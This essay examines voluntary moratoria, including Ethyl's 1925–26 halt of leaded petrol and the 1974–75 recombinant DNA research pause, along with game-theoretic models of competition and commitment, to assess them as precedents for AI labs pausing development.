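# Voluntary corporate moratoria on profitable technologies as precedents for AI pauses

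## Voluntary moratoria and the problem of competitors

In a voluntary moratorium, companies or researchers stop selling, making or researching something although no law in force requires them to. Companies have halted sales of leaded petrol, a stain-repellent chemical and facial recognition software for police, and biologists once postponed a class of experiments on DNA. Each halt raises the question of whether the harm stops when one firm stops on its own, or whether a rival sells instead. That question now applies to AI. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development in September 2026. Two months earlier, 1,386 employees of such companies had written in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that each company is under competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow".

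Unlike a phase-out, which ends a product permanently in planned stages, a moratorium leaves open the possibility that the firm will start again. Its exit condition is the event or date that should end the halt, such as a new law or a safety review, though a firm may well announce a moratorium without one. Its scope is the set of products, customers and activities it covers. Scope often matters more than the announcement, since a firm can stop very little and still call it a moratorium.

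Firms can halt a use, a product, a line of research or a training run. A firm that halts a use keeps selling the product but refuses some customers or purposes, as when a software company stops selling to the police but continues selling to shops. It loses only part of the product's revenue and could resume within a day. A firm that halts a product stops selling it to everyone, and both customers and competitors looking for orders notice at once. A firm that halts a line of research loses no current sales but gives up a possible lead, and outsiders can hardly tell whether the work has stopped.

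A training run is the computing process by which developers build or improve an AI model. It may be pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, in which the model learns from a large body of data, or later reinforcement learning (RL), in which developers reward successful behaviour on tasks. A company can stop a training run for its next frontier model (one of the most capable at the time) and keep selling its existing models, so the pause may not affect revenue for months.

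### Degrees of "voluntary"

Even with "no law in force", most firms that stop do so with a law, a lawsuit or a protest in view. Herbert Phillips, technical director of a trade association of appliance makers, thought that "the only way to avoid government regulation is to move faster than the government". Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998) quote him in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* and model his advice. In the model, firms first choose how far to cut their pollution, and consumers then decide whether to bear the cost of organising and lobbying for a stricter rule. If the firms have cut enough, consumers don't lobby. This works only when organising costs are in a middle range. If organising is very expensive, the firms face no threat and do nothing. If it is very cheap, they would have to cut so much to prevent lobbying that they prefer to risk regulation.

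The same economists looked for the effect in American data. Releases of seventeen unregulated toxic chemicals fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1992. The economists used conservation group membership per head to measure the threat of regulation in each state, and corrected for the chance that pollution itself drives people to join. They found lower releases where membership was higher. The inference is indirect, since a state with many conservationists probably also has critical customers and a critical press. Although no law required the cuts, federal law made them visible by requiring the disclosure of toxics information from 1987.

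Segerson and Miceli's *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997) also treats a background threat of legislation as the reason polluters enter voluntary agreements. It is less clear whether the public gains. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, argue that firms can use modest restraints to ward off stricter public ones, whereas Maxwell and his co-authors derive conditions under which both consumers and firms end up better off than after a lobbying fight. The two claims are compatible, because a weak restraint can still be better than a costly fight over a law that lobbyists would have watered down. In practice, a study of a "voluntary" halt needs to establish what the firm expected to happen if it carried on.

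### Duration, credibility and competitors

Three questions decide how much a past moratorium can teach. How long did it last? What made it credible? Did competitors change their behaviour?

The evidence on duration consists of the moratorium's start and end dates, backed by sales or production records where they exist, and how it ended. A moratorium succeeds as a bridge if it lasts until a law replaces it, but not if the firm drops it when a contract becomes available, even if it ran for longer.

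The credibility of a voluntary moratorium is harder to judge, because a kept promise proves little if the firm had no reason to break it. Better evidence is how much the firm would have lost by breaking the promise and who would have known. A moratorium is more credible if the firm has closed a factory, signed a contract, let in an outside inspector, or published in advance the conditions for ending it. Large exceptions to what it covers make it less credible.

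The most important evidence of how a halt affected competitors is their output before and after it, followed by when they stopped and the reasons they gave at the time. The usual mistake is to credit the first firm with a change caused by a later law or a cheaper substitute. Observers can also give restraint too little credit. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), which discusses states more than firms, Matthijs Maas warned that people looking back at an abandoned technology tend to assume it was never viable, and so miss cases in which concern about risk was decisive. He added that technologies nobody built end up as footnotes, which makes restraint look rarer than it was.

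### An example with two firms

Suppose two firms sell the same harmful product. Each earns 8 if both sell, and a firm that sells alone earns 12. Each firm that sells also causes a harm of 5 to itself and 5 to the other, through effects such as lawsuits or damage to the industry's reputation. The table shows the net result for one firm, and the other firm faces the same payoffs.

| | Rival pauses | Rival sells |
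|---|---|---|
| **Firm sells** | 12 − 5 = 7 | 8 − 10 = −2 |
| **Firm pauses** | 0 | −5 |

Selling is better than pausing by 7 if the rival pauses and by 3 if the rival sells. So both sell and end at −2, though each would prefer the joint pause at 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and joint selling is its only Nash equilibrium. In *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, Myerson (2009) defines a Nash equilibrium as a prediction in which each player's strategy is best for that player, given what the others are predicted to do.

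A pausing firm may have a substitute, a product that serves the same customers without the feature that caused the concern. If the substitute earns more than 7, pausing is better whatever the rival does. If it earns less than 3, it changes nothing. If it earns between 3 and 7, pausing is better only when the rival sells. For instance, if each firm has a substitute worth 5, the stable outcome is that one firm pauses and the other keeps selling. One firm can therefore sincerely maintain a moratorium for years without its competitor ever joining.

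A penalty on selling has the same effect as a substitute, because it lowers the value of selling by as much as the substitute raises the value of pausing. The penalty may be a fine, a boycott or the loss of good staff. It may also be only a risk. A firm that goes by the average result would count an even chance of losing 16 in court as a loss of 8, which is enough.

In the example so far, one firm's exit halves the harm, but rivals may cancel that reduction by supplying what the pausing firm no longer supplies. Suppose the remaining seller takes over the whole market and causes harm of 10 by itself. The seller now nets 2 and the pausing firm −10. Selling is still better, by 2 if the rival pauses and by 8 if it sells. A substitute worth between 2 and 8 makes pausing better only if the rival pauses too. Both firms selling is then stable, and so is both firms pausing. Myerson describes a game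 of this type in which two friendly players get 50 each and two aggressive ones 20 each, while a player who turns friendly alone drops to 0. Each would prefer to be friendly if sure that the other would be. With full replacement, then, firms that have a decent substitute need assurance that their rivals will pause more than they need extra money.

Firms can also slow down without stopping. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models AI labs that choose what share of their computing power goes into making models more capable. Faster labs have better odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins them all. With three labs, the critical period of development lasts 18 months if they race and 69 months under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow only part of the way towards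 it. If one of *N* labs slows only slightly, its rivals also slow down if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each surviving lab keeps anyway, and speed up if it is less. For three labs the threshold is 3, which is exactly the ratio in Gan's baseline. The inputs come from a scenario, so the durations are only illustrative. The threshold is more useful because it shows that one lab's restraint may not spread to others. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states choosing between racing and pausing, and there too the outcome depends on the payoffs, including the possibility that winning is a net loss.

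Antitrust law makes it risky for two firms to agree on a joint pause, even if both prefer one. According to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), firms that pause together may breach section 1 of the US Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. A firm that pauses alone may also restrict output, but it has made no agreement that section 1 could prohibit. Maxwell and colleagues argued that their model supports letting industries coordinate voluntary pollution cuts. Without such permission, a firm can influence its rival only through its own public actions.

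### Credible commitment

A credible commitment is a promise others can rely on because breaking it would bring a penalty or be seen. The classic source is *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) by the economist Thomas Schelling. In its second chapter, first published as the article *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), Schelling argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". His example is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, who collects $5,000 if the buyer pays more than $16,000. A higher price would then leave the buyer worse off than not buying the house, so a seller who sees the bet can take $16,000 or nothing. The weakness, Schelling notes, is that the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet.

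In the two-firm example, a firm could deposit 8 with an outsider and forfeit it on the first sale. Its pause would then be credible, because selling would not be worthwhile whatever the rival did. But the rival would know it had the market to itself and would collect 7. An unconditional pause, however firm, means the rival no longer risks its worst outcome.

A conditional commitment does better. If the first firm can bind itself to pause for as long as the rival pauses, and to sell if the rival sells, the rival gets 0 by pausing and −2 by selling, so it pauses. The threat to sell needs no deposit, because the first firm would want to sell anyway if the rival did. A deposit is needed only for the promise to pause, since breaking it once the rival has paused is worth 7 to the first firm. Schelling says that a promise is required "whenever an agreement leaves any incentive to cheat".

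Schelling's conditions for a believable promise also apply to corporate moratoria. A firm can stake its reputation only if both the pledge and the outcome are public. Loopholes weaken the pledge as soon as the other side can see them. If nobody can observe the conduct that matters, the promise has to concern something the parties can observe, even if that means drawing an arbitrary line. For example, a firm can visibly break a promise to "ship none after 1 March", but not a promise to "develop this responsibly". Schelling also suggests dividing a large promise into small ones. Two donors who each pledge a million dollars on condition that the other gives too may both be tempted to cheat, but if they pay in small alternating instalments, neither ever risks more than one instalment. Firms could similarly pause a month at a time, provided that each could check on the other.

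Maxwell and his co-authors suggest that a company could make a physical or legal commitment, either by building the restraint into its production technology or by selling an environmental group the right to dictate its method of production. Both are much harder to reverse than a pledge made in a press release.

### Raising rivals' costs

A firm that has stopped, or is about to, often asks the government to make everyone else stop as well. This may supply the missing common rule, but it may also be a way to hurt competitors. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) gave a name to the tactic of backing a restriction because it burdens competitors more than oneself. The paper compares this tactic with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss until its competitors give up. Predatory pricing takes large financial reserves and loses money now for uncertain profits later. Raising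 rivals' costs is profitable at once, even if no rival leaves the market, because those rivals produce less and the price goes up. Roughly, the tactic is profitable when it raises the price the firm can get for its present output by more than it raises the firm's own average cost. A mandatory product standard can exclude competitors at almost no cost to the firm that lobbied for it.

The two-firm example shows why motives are hard to tell apart. Suppose only the first firm has a substitute, worth 4. It pauses and gets −1, while its rival sells alone and gets 7. A legal ban would leave the first firm with 4 and the rival with 0. The first firm gains 5 from a law that also ends the harm, so it would campaign for that law whether it cared about the harm or only about its own gain.

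Economists interpret voluntary restraint in opposite ways. Innes and Sam (2008) note that a voluntary cut in pollution may deter lobbying for tighter standards, or may prompt tighter standards that raise rivals' costs. Lyon wrote in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* that a sudden turn to voluntary environmental protection looks "strange, if not downright suspicious" to anyone who expects firms to use the state against their competitors. AI companies meet the same suspicion. David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, called a plan by Anthropic's chief executive for mandatory audits and pauses "regulatory capture", arguing that big labs can absorb the fixed costs but small developers cannot (quoted in Ya Libnan, *AI leaders beg*, 2026).

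The timing of a firm's action and who bears the cost offer some evidence of its motives. A firm bears a real cost if it stops selling a product before it has a replacement, or if it backs a rule that restricts its own best product. If it calls for a law just after patenting a substitute, it is reasonable to suspect it of seeking a commercial advantage, though the law may still be a good one. Salop and Scheffman judged such tactics by their effects on prices, profits and what consumers get for their money. By that standard, a measure that raises costs and prices without raising demand is a loss, but their analysis does not count harms such as poisoned workers or a damaged atmosphere.

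## Leaded petrol: the sales suspension of 1925–26

On 5 May 1925 the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation stopped distributing tetraethyl lead, a petrol additive that had been on the American market for just over two years. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey had formed the company. The chemical firm du Pont, which owned a third of General Motors, was the largest maker of the additive, according to Bill Kovarik's *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead*. No federal law required the halt. Sales resumed in 1926, after a government committee found no good grounds for a ban, and motorists burned leaded petrol for decades afterwards.

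A petrol engine compresses a mixture of fuel and air before a spark ignites it. Higher compression gets more work out of each gallon, but with the American petrol of the time it also caused "knock", an abnormally fast burn that drivers heard on hills and that could damage the engine. Adding about one part of tetraethyl lead to 1,300 parts of petrol stopped the knock.

### From the first warnings to the halt

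Officials doubted the safety of leaded petrol before it went on sale in February 1923. *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) traces these doubts to October 1922, when the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably linger along busy streets. The service's head, the Surgeon General, asked du Pont's chairman whether anyone had considered the public's health. Thomas Midgley, who had led the discovery at General Motors, replied that the question had received serious thought, although "no actual experimental data has been taken". General Motors then paid the federal Bureau of Mines to study the dangers. By 1924 the contract gave Ethyl the right to approve anything the Bureau published.

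In the last week of October 1924, five workers died of lead poisoning at Standard Oil's Bayway works in New Jersey. Another 35 of the 49 men in the unit suffered tremors, hallucinations and other severe symptoms. New York City, New York State, Philadelphia and many other places banned leaded petrol. The Bureau of Mines released its preliminary findings the day after the fifth death and reported no danger to the public. Scientists including David Edsall, dean of Harvard's medical school, criticised the Bureau's work. Newspapers and labour activists uncovered other deaths at du Pont's plant in Deepwater, New Jersey, and at General Motors' site in Dayton, Ohio.

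Some of the official resistance was already weakening by the time Ethyl stopped. The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson complained in a February 1925 letter that New York's Public Health Council had just virtually authorised sales, and he urged the Surgeon General to appoint an investigating commission. Ethyl's E. W. Webb later said that the board had voted unanimously for the halt, "without any pressure whatsoever", on learning that prominent scientists disagreed about the hazard. The claim of no pressure is hard to believe, since workers had died, sales had been banned in some places and a federal conference was two weeks away. Still, the halt went further than the bans, because it also covered states where sales were legal. Du Pont stopped making the additive at Ethyl's request. Customers could keep using supplies they already had, and some in Ohio did.

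### The conference of 20 May 1925

The Surgeon General, H. S. Cumming, held a one-day conference in Washington with companies, scientists, health officials and labour representatives. The verbatim record is the United States Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference to Determine Whether or Not There Is a Public Health Question* (1925). Cumming told the meeting that his service could investigate and inform but could not restrict the additive, and that restrictions were a matter for states and cities.

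Charles Kettering, Ethyl's president, argued that leaded petrol would save fuel. He expected Americans to burn 12 billion gallons of petrol that year and 15 billion the next, and thought engines built for higher compression could get at least 50 percent more out of a gallon. Du Pont's W. F. Harrington conceded that men had died making the additive but said the company had corrected the faults in its plants. Frank Howard, who also spoke for Ethyl, called the additive an "apparent gift of God". He said the companies could not in conscience abandon it over a mere possibility of harm and had to go by "not fears but facts".

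Henderson replied that lead accumulates in the body. A printer or painter who already carried as much lead as he could tolerate might fall ill from the little more he breathed in from exhaust. Henderson also doubted that doctors would notice. In Danbury, Connecticut, ordinary physicians had failed to recognise mercury poisoning in hatters whose hands shook too badly to lift a glass of water. A month earlier he had predicted, in a speech quoted in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use before the public and the government awakens".

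Alice Hamilton, Harvard's professor of industrial medicine, pointed out that inspectors might control conditions inside a factory but not across a whole country. She asked the chemists to look for a substitute for lead. She said that in 1917, in the middle of a war, only twelve deaths had led Britain to replace a poisonous solvent used on fighter planes.

Ethyl regarded its halt as voluntary, as the argument over the conference's closing resolution shows. Two doctors, New York State's health commissioner and Haven Emerson of Columbia University, proposed that the Surgeon General appoint an expert committee to report by 1 January 1926 if possible, and that distribution stop until then. Howard was inclined to agree that sales should stop, but objected "most strenuously to this conference taking such action". Webb protested that Ethyl was "being forced to do something which we would voluntarily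 do". The doctors gave way, and the conference instead endorsed Ethyl's decision to stop "temporarily" as wise. Howard was one of the resolution's seconders.

Ethyl accepted a review without formally binding itself to wait for the result. This commitment was weak because the company had put up nothing that it would forfeit by resuming sales early. But it could hardly have resumed sales unnoticed, with pumps on public roads and reporters following the story.

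### What the committee examined

Cumming appointed seven scientists, including Edsall, the critic of the Bureau of Mines, under William Howell, a physiologist at Johns Hopkins University. The conference had specified, at the request of Grace Burnham, a labour delegate, that only public funds should pay for the work. J. P. Leake, a Public Health Service surgeon, ran the work, and his team described its methods in the United States Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926).

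The deadline left Leake only a few months to observe any newly exposed group, so he looked for men who had already used leaded petrol for some time and found them in Dayton and Cincinnati. His team examined the men in those two cities on fifteen days between 6 October and 5 November 1925. The study covered 252 men, including a comparison group from two factories with heavy lead dust. Of the 252, 134 handled leaded petrol or drove vehicles that ran on it.

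One of the main tests looked for stippling, the specks that appear in red blood cells when the body absorbs lead.

| Group | Men | Work and exposure | Definite stippling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | City employees driving on ordinary petrol | 12% |
| B | 77 | Utility company employees driving on leaded petrol | 12% |
| C | 21 | Garage and filling-station workers, ordinary petrol | More than A and B |
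| D | 57 | Garage and filling-station workers, leaded petrol | More than C |
| E | 61 | Factory workers exposed to lead dust | Over 90% |

Chemists also measured lead in 199 stool samples, and physicians tested the strength of the men's forearms, because lead can weaken the muscles that lift the wrist. The study was careful for its time. Each man received a random number, and only the physician who took his work history knew his exposure. Laboratory staff examined a blood slide for 90 minutes before calling it negative.

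The stool samples showed much the same pattern as the blood samples. Drivers who used leaded petrol excreted no more lead than other drivers. Garage workers who handled it excreted somewhat more than those who did not, but much less than the factory workers. The physicians diagnosed 14 cases of lead poisoning among the factory workers and none in the other groups.

The physicians had one doubtful case in group D, a man who filled 50 to 70 cars a night in a barely ventilated garage and probably had the heaviest exposure to leaded petrol of anyone in the study. Twelve days before his examination, a loose hose had splashed two quarts of it over him, but he reported that he had already been drowsy for four months and that his arms had twitched for about a year. The physicians saw no evidence that the lead was to blame, and exhaust fumes in the garage could well have made him ill. Still, he was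 the only man outside group E whose symptoms suggested lead poisoning.

In *Report of Committee of Seven Recognized Authorities Appointed by the Surgeon General*, Howell, Chesley and colleagues (1926) concluded on 17 January that there were "at present no good grounds for prohibiting the use of ethyl gasoline", provided that proper rules controlled its distribution and use. But they had studied few men for a comparatively short time. They warned that wider use might create quite different conditions, and that even the slight storage of lead they had seen might in time cause recognisable poisoning or less obvious chronic disease. They wrote that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse" and wanted Congress to pay for more.

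### Why the study could not settle the question

The men had typically been exposed for about two years, but Henderson worried about a poison that builds up slowly. Nearly all of them were fit enough to work, so the study would have missed anyone who had fallen ill and left. It also included no women or children.

By comparing drivers in groups A and B, Leake could detect extra lead from a driver's own car, but not lead that all the cars together spread through the city air, because both groups breathed that air. Leaded petrol had also never made up more than 5 percent of sales in either city, so nobody there had yet lived with heavy leaded exhaust in the streets.

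The sample was also small. If leaded petrol had made one in a hundred exposed men ill within two years, the chance of finding no cases among 134 men would still have been about one in four (0.99^134). The same rate would mean 10,000 cases in a million people.

The physicians also were not looking for the kinds of harm that researchers later established. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* (2022) lists lower IQ and attention disorders in children, and heart disease, strokes and early death in adults. Testing the wrists of Dayton's drivers could not have detected a loss of a few IQ points in the city's children.

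### The return to the market

A second public conference, which Hamilton and Burnham attended, unanimously adopted the committee's report on 19 January 1926. In May the Public Health Service presented proposed rules to state health officers. The rules capped the concentration of the additive and called for warning signs at pumps and regular blood tests for the workers who made it. Each state could decide whether to adopt them.

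Production stayed shut for over nine months, according to Rosner and Markowitz. By 11 September 1926, Standard Oil filling stations had put up big signs announcing that Ethyl was back. *Ethyl Gas* (Sparks, 1926) mocked the signs in the Communist *Daily Worker*. The suspension therefore lasted between nine and sixteen months, while New York City's legal ban lasted more than three years.

Use of leaded petrol peaked in the 1970s and 1980s, when almost every country added lead to its motor fuel, according to *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*. The US Environmental Protection Agency first proposed health-based limits on lead in petrol in February 1972. Chicago did not ban all sales of leaded petrol until 1984, according to Environmental History's *Ethyl lead gas history*.

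### What rivals could do

General Motors held the patent on using tetraethyl lead as a fuel additive, and Standard Oil held one on making it. When Ethyl halted sales, competitors could not simply take over its customers, so the product left the market. The case gives no evidence on whether competitors follow a firm that stops, because Ethyl's competitors had no leaded petrol of their own to withdraw.

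There were other ways of preventing knock. Kettering himself told the conference that alcohols and benzol, a liquid made from coal, allowed high compression. But he said benzol quickly filled the cylinders with flaky carbon. Engines also needed a lot of it. His standard test fuel contained 40 percent benzol, whereas lead did a similar job at less than a tenth of 1 percent. Treating all 12 billion gallons of that year's petrol would have taken nearly 5 billion gallons of benzol, or about 9 million gallons of tetraethyl lead. Henderson answered that chemists at Yale knew of other possible additives, and engineers there thought better engines might cope with the existing fuel. Neither side had shown that a substitute could be supplied at that scale, though a ban might have given someone a reason to try to supply one.

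The halt cost Ethyl's owners little. They had sold about 300 million gallons of leaded petrol in 27 months, roughly 1 percent of American consumption at the 1925 rate. Kettering said that General Motors had not yet redesigned its engines around the additive. Its cars could therefore still run on ordinary petrol, which Standard Oil could still sell.

### A pause for review, or a route to clearance?

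The companies arguably acted responsibly. They stopped sales nationwide when no federal agency could have forced them to, and accepted a publicly funded study with one of their critics on the committee. The study could also have gone against them. If the drivers in group B had had results like those of the factory workers in group E, Ethyl could hardly have gone back on sale.

Ethyl's response to the committee's findings makes the other reading more convincing. The committee had cleared a product with a small market share and warned that the hazard might change as use spread. A company that wanted to know whether it did could have resumed sales in a few cities and paid independent doctors to monitor the results. Ethyl's patents would have kept rivals out of the rest of the country in the meantime, so competition does not excuse how quickly it returned. The earlier contract with the Bureau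 of Mines also suggests that the companies valued a government endorsement more than an independent inquiry.

Public money and blind testing corrected the worst faults of the Bureau's study. But the committee's question and deadline were set at a meeting where Ethyl's representatives had a say, and the committee had no authority to continue the investigation. Under the proposed rules, the additive's distributor would select at least 40 workers for regular testing, with the Public Health Service's advice. These would be men who mixed the concentrated fluid into petrol, not members of the public. According to LibreTexts' *Tetraethyllead*, the committee's call for further independent study went unheeded.

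When the Environmental Protection Agency took up the question in 1972, it applied a different burden of proof, reading the Clean Air Act as allowing precautions without irrefutable evidence of harm. Even then, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, the official in charge struggled to find scientists who would publicly support limits, and there were still few published studies to justify them.

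## Recombinant DNA: the research moratorium of 1974–75

On 26 July 1974, eleven American biologists asked colleagues around the world to put off two types of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms. The halt lasted seven months, until a conference at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, ended it in late February 1975. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, issued guidelines in June 1976.

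Scientists undertook this moratorium before there was an industry. Unlike Ethyl, which had stopped selling a product, the biologists had nothing to sell and gave up only time and perhaps the credit for being first. But Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic technique while the moratorium was still in force, and within four years of that application a company had used bacteria to make human insulin.

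### Joining DNA from different species

To make recombinant DNA, a scientist can cut the DNA of two organisms with the same enzyme. EcoRI, the enzyme behind the breakthroughs of the early 1970s, leaves short "sticky" ends on every piece, so pieces from different species join in a test tube. A second enzyme seals the joins. The scientist usually attaches the foreign DNA to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, and puts it into the common laboratory bacterium *E. coli*, which copies the plasmid and the foreign DNA each time it divides. If the bacterium can also read the foreign gene, it may make the protein the gene codes for, such as insulin.

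The choice of bacterium caused much of the worry. *E. coli* also lives in the human gut and swaps genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. If a strain with a gene from a cancer virus escaped, it might spread that gene among people. Other strains might resist antibiotics or produce a toxin such as botulinum. Allan Campbell, a Stanford biologist, worried that giving nitrogen-fixing genes to bacteria that lacked them might disturb the chemical cycles of whole ecosystems. He thought the chance of a catastrophe was minute, but a few thousand extra cancer deaths seemed less significant by comparison. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports these fears and notes that the scientists themselves often called them speculative.

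### One laboratory stops first

The moratorium of 1974 followed an earlier halt in a single laboratory. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a student of the biochemist Paul Berg at Stanford, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause cancer, into *E. coli*. After she described the plan at a summer course, Robert Pollack, one of the teachers, telephoned Berg to object. Berg saw no real danger at first, but after consulting colleagues he suspended the work that winter. Mertz later found a much easier way to join DNA and used it in June 1972 to make the hybrid molecules, but she destroyed them instead of putting them into bacteria. She said she did not want to be the person who "created a monster that killed a million people" (Distillations, *An Absolute Good?*, 2025).

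Other scientists soon used her method. Stanley Cohen, who worked down the hall from Berg, and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), cloned bacterial DNA in March 1973. By October they had also cloned frog DNA with John Morrow, one of Berg's students, who had not told Berg. Berg was upset because his group had lost its claim to be first. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) argues that by suspending his experiment, Berg had inadvertently given Cohen and Boyer the chance to clone DNA first.

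This is only partly a case of replacement by rivals. Cohen and Boyer took over the discovery but not the experiment that had frightened Pollack, since they used no tumour viruses. Their plasmids did carry genes for antibiotic resistance, which raised a separate worry. Their easier method also let others attempt the experiment Berg had given up. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, scientists began asking for plasmids, and some were planning the same kind of tumour-virus experiment. Berg recalled being "really shocked".

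### The Berg letter

Boyer described the new method at a conference in June 1973, and worried listeners voted to write to the US National Academy of Sciences. The Academy turned to Berg, who convened a small committee in April 1974. The committee's appeal, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), now known as the Berg letter, appeared in *Science*, *Nature* and the Academy's journal.

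In it the committee asked scientists to defer two types of experiment:

- **Type 1:** making new plasmids that might give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to form toxins, that such bacteria did not already have. This included plasmids with new combinations of resistance to clinically useful antibiotics.
- **Type 2:** joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other DNA that copies itself.

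The committee asked only for caution about a further kind of experiment, joining animal DNA to plasmids or bacterial viruses. It said such plans should be "carefully weighed" because the DNA of many animals shares sequences with tumour viruses. It also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early in 1975.

Berg signed as chairman. The other signatories were David Baltimore, Boyer, Cohen, Ronald Davis, David Hogness, Daniel Nathans, Richard Roblin, James Watson, Sherman Weissman and Norton Zinder. Several were leaders in the work they wanted to limit. Baltimore, for example, put aside his plans to study polio with the new technique.

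The scope was convenient for some of the letter's signers. The letter cites unpublished work by Hogness, Davis and Boyer on putting fruit-fly DNA into bacteria, as well as the frog experiment by Morrow, Cohen and Boyer. It asked only for caution with this kind of work, so they could continue. But Grace found that the committee kept its list short partly so that other scientists would accept it. The experts who ranked the experiments seven months later also considered the fly and frog work fairly safe. They were much more wary of DNA from mammals, which the letter had treated no more strictly than DNA from flies or frogs.

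The condition for ending the moratorium was loose. Scientists were to wait until someone had tried to evaluate the hazards and had reached "some resolution of the outstanding questions". But the promised meeting gave everyone a rough idea of when the moratorium might end.

### Asilomar and the return to work

More than 140 scientists from 16 countries met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975, with a few lawyers and 16 journalists. Watson had changed his mind since signing the letter and wanted the halt lifted with or without guidelines. The participants could not agree on which experiments were dangerous. On the last evening the lawyers explained that scientists and their institutions might be liable if an experiment harmed someone. By most accounts, this frightened the audience into wanting rules.

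Berg and the other organisers wrote a draft overnight. They had hoped to avoid a vote because they expected no consensus, but the participants insisted on voting and approved the draft by a large majority. Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg voted against it. There may have been less agreement than the vote suggests, since Cohen later said that people who disagreed had been afraid to say so.

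Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) concluded in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that most of the work could go ahead, with containment that matched the estimated risk.

| Containment | Main precautions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | DNA from bacteria that exchange genes in nature |
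| Low | No pipetting by mouth, staff only, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols | DNA from frogs and other cold-blooded animals |
| Moderate | Gloves, lowered air pressure, weakened bacteria and plasmids | DNA from mammals, most DNA from animal viruses |
| High | Air locks, showers, treatment of waste and exhaust air | New antibiotic resistance in the most virulent human pathogens |
| Still deferred | None thought adequate | DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, toxin genes, cultures of more than 10 litres that could make harmful products |

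The most important new safeguard was weakened bacteria, which would barely be able to multiply outside the laboratory and so were expected to do little harm even if a technician made a mistake. But these strains were still under development in February 1975, and most experiments with animal viruses had to wait for them. Toxin genes stayed off limits altogether. The formal moratorium lasted seven months, but some of the experiments it covered were delayed longer. Watson later said his own work was delayed by "a couple of" years.

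### The NIH guidelines and the Cambridge dispute

The day after the conference, the new NIH advisory committee adopted interim rules based on the Asilomar statement. The NIH issued its full guidelines on 23 June 1976. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the guidelines' two containment scales. Physical containment ran from P1, ordinary good practice, to P4, with air locks and showers. Biological containment ran from EK1, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, to EK3. At EK2, on average only one bacterium in 100 million was supposed to survive outside the laboratory. At EK3, scientists also had to confirm the strain's safety by feeding it to animals.

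These guidelines were a condition of NIH grants and had no wider legal force. A university that broke them could lose its funding, but a company that paid for its own research could ignore them.

On the day the NIH issued the guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on Harvard's plan for a new containment laboratory. The mayor, Al Vellucci, had already asked in the press whether this was "the answer to Dr. Frankenstein's dream". Two weeks later the council voted for a three-month moratorium of its own and a review board of residents, including a nun, an engineer and a nurse. The board visited laboratories, staged a debate between two Nobel laureates and heard more than 100 hours of testimony.

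The board let the research continue, with safeguards similar to the NIH's. Cambridge then became the first city to pass a law on recombinant DNA. Unlike a grant condition, a city law could also bind companies. An opinion piece that presents the episode as a model for governing AI credits these clear rules with attracting biotechnology firms to Cambridge (Observer, 2026). The rules may have helped, but Harvard and MIT would have been a strong attraction without them.

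Congress never passed a law, although its members had introduced 16 bills by 1978. In February of that year, Berg drafted a revision of his letter, in which he counted more than 250 studies with "no indication of harm to humans or the environment". He didn't publish it, because support for legislation was already fading. The NIH relaxed its rules at the end of 1978 and in January 1980 moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of containment. By 2015, according to Grace, the guidelines placed few constraints on this research.

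### Was the halt "universally observed"?

The National Library of Medicine and Grace both say that scientists universally observed the moratorium. Grace cites a 2004 article by Berg. Berg was well placed to know, but he was also the moratorium's chief author, and his letter provided for no inspections or penalties.

Open defiance of the moratorium would have been easy to see, because biologists earn credit by publishing. But a laboratory could have hidden a breach by doing a deferred experiment in the autumn of 1974 and writing it up after Asilomar as if it were new.

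Something similar may have happened at UCSF in 1977, though under the NIH guidelines rather than the moratorium. Between January and March, Axel Ullrich cloned the rat insulin gene using the plasmid pBR322, which the NIH had approved but not yet certified for use. His colleagues discovered the mistake on 4 February, carried on working with the clones and eventually destroyed them. The team then published a paper in *Science* that named a different plasmid, one that the NIH had certified. But the experiment had apparently taken only three weeks after certification, and some suspected that the team had not done it as described. An observer in Boyer's laboratory at the time wrote that among the young scientists it seemed "almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

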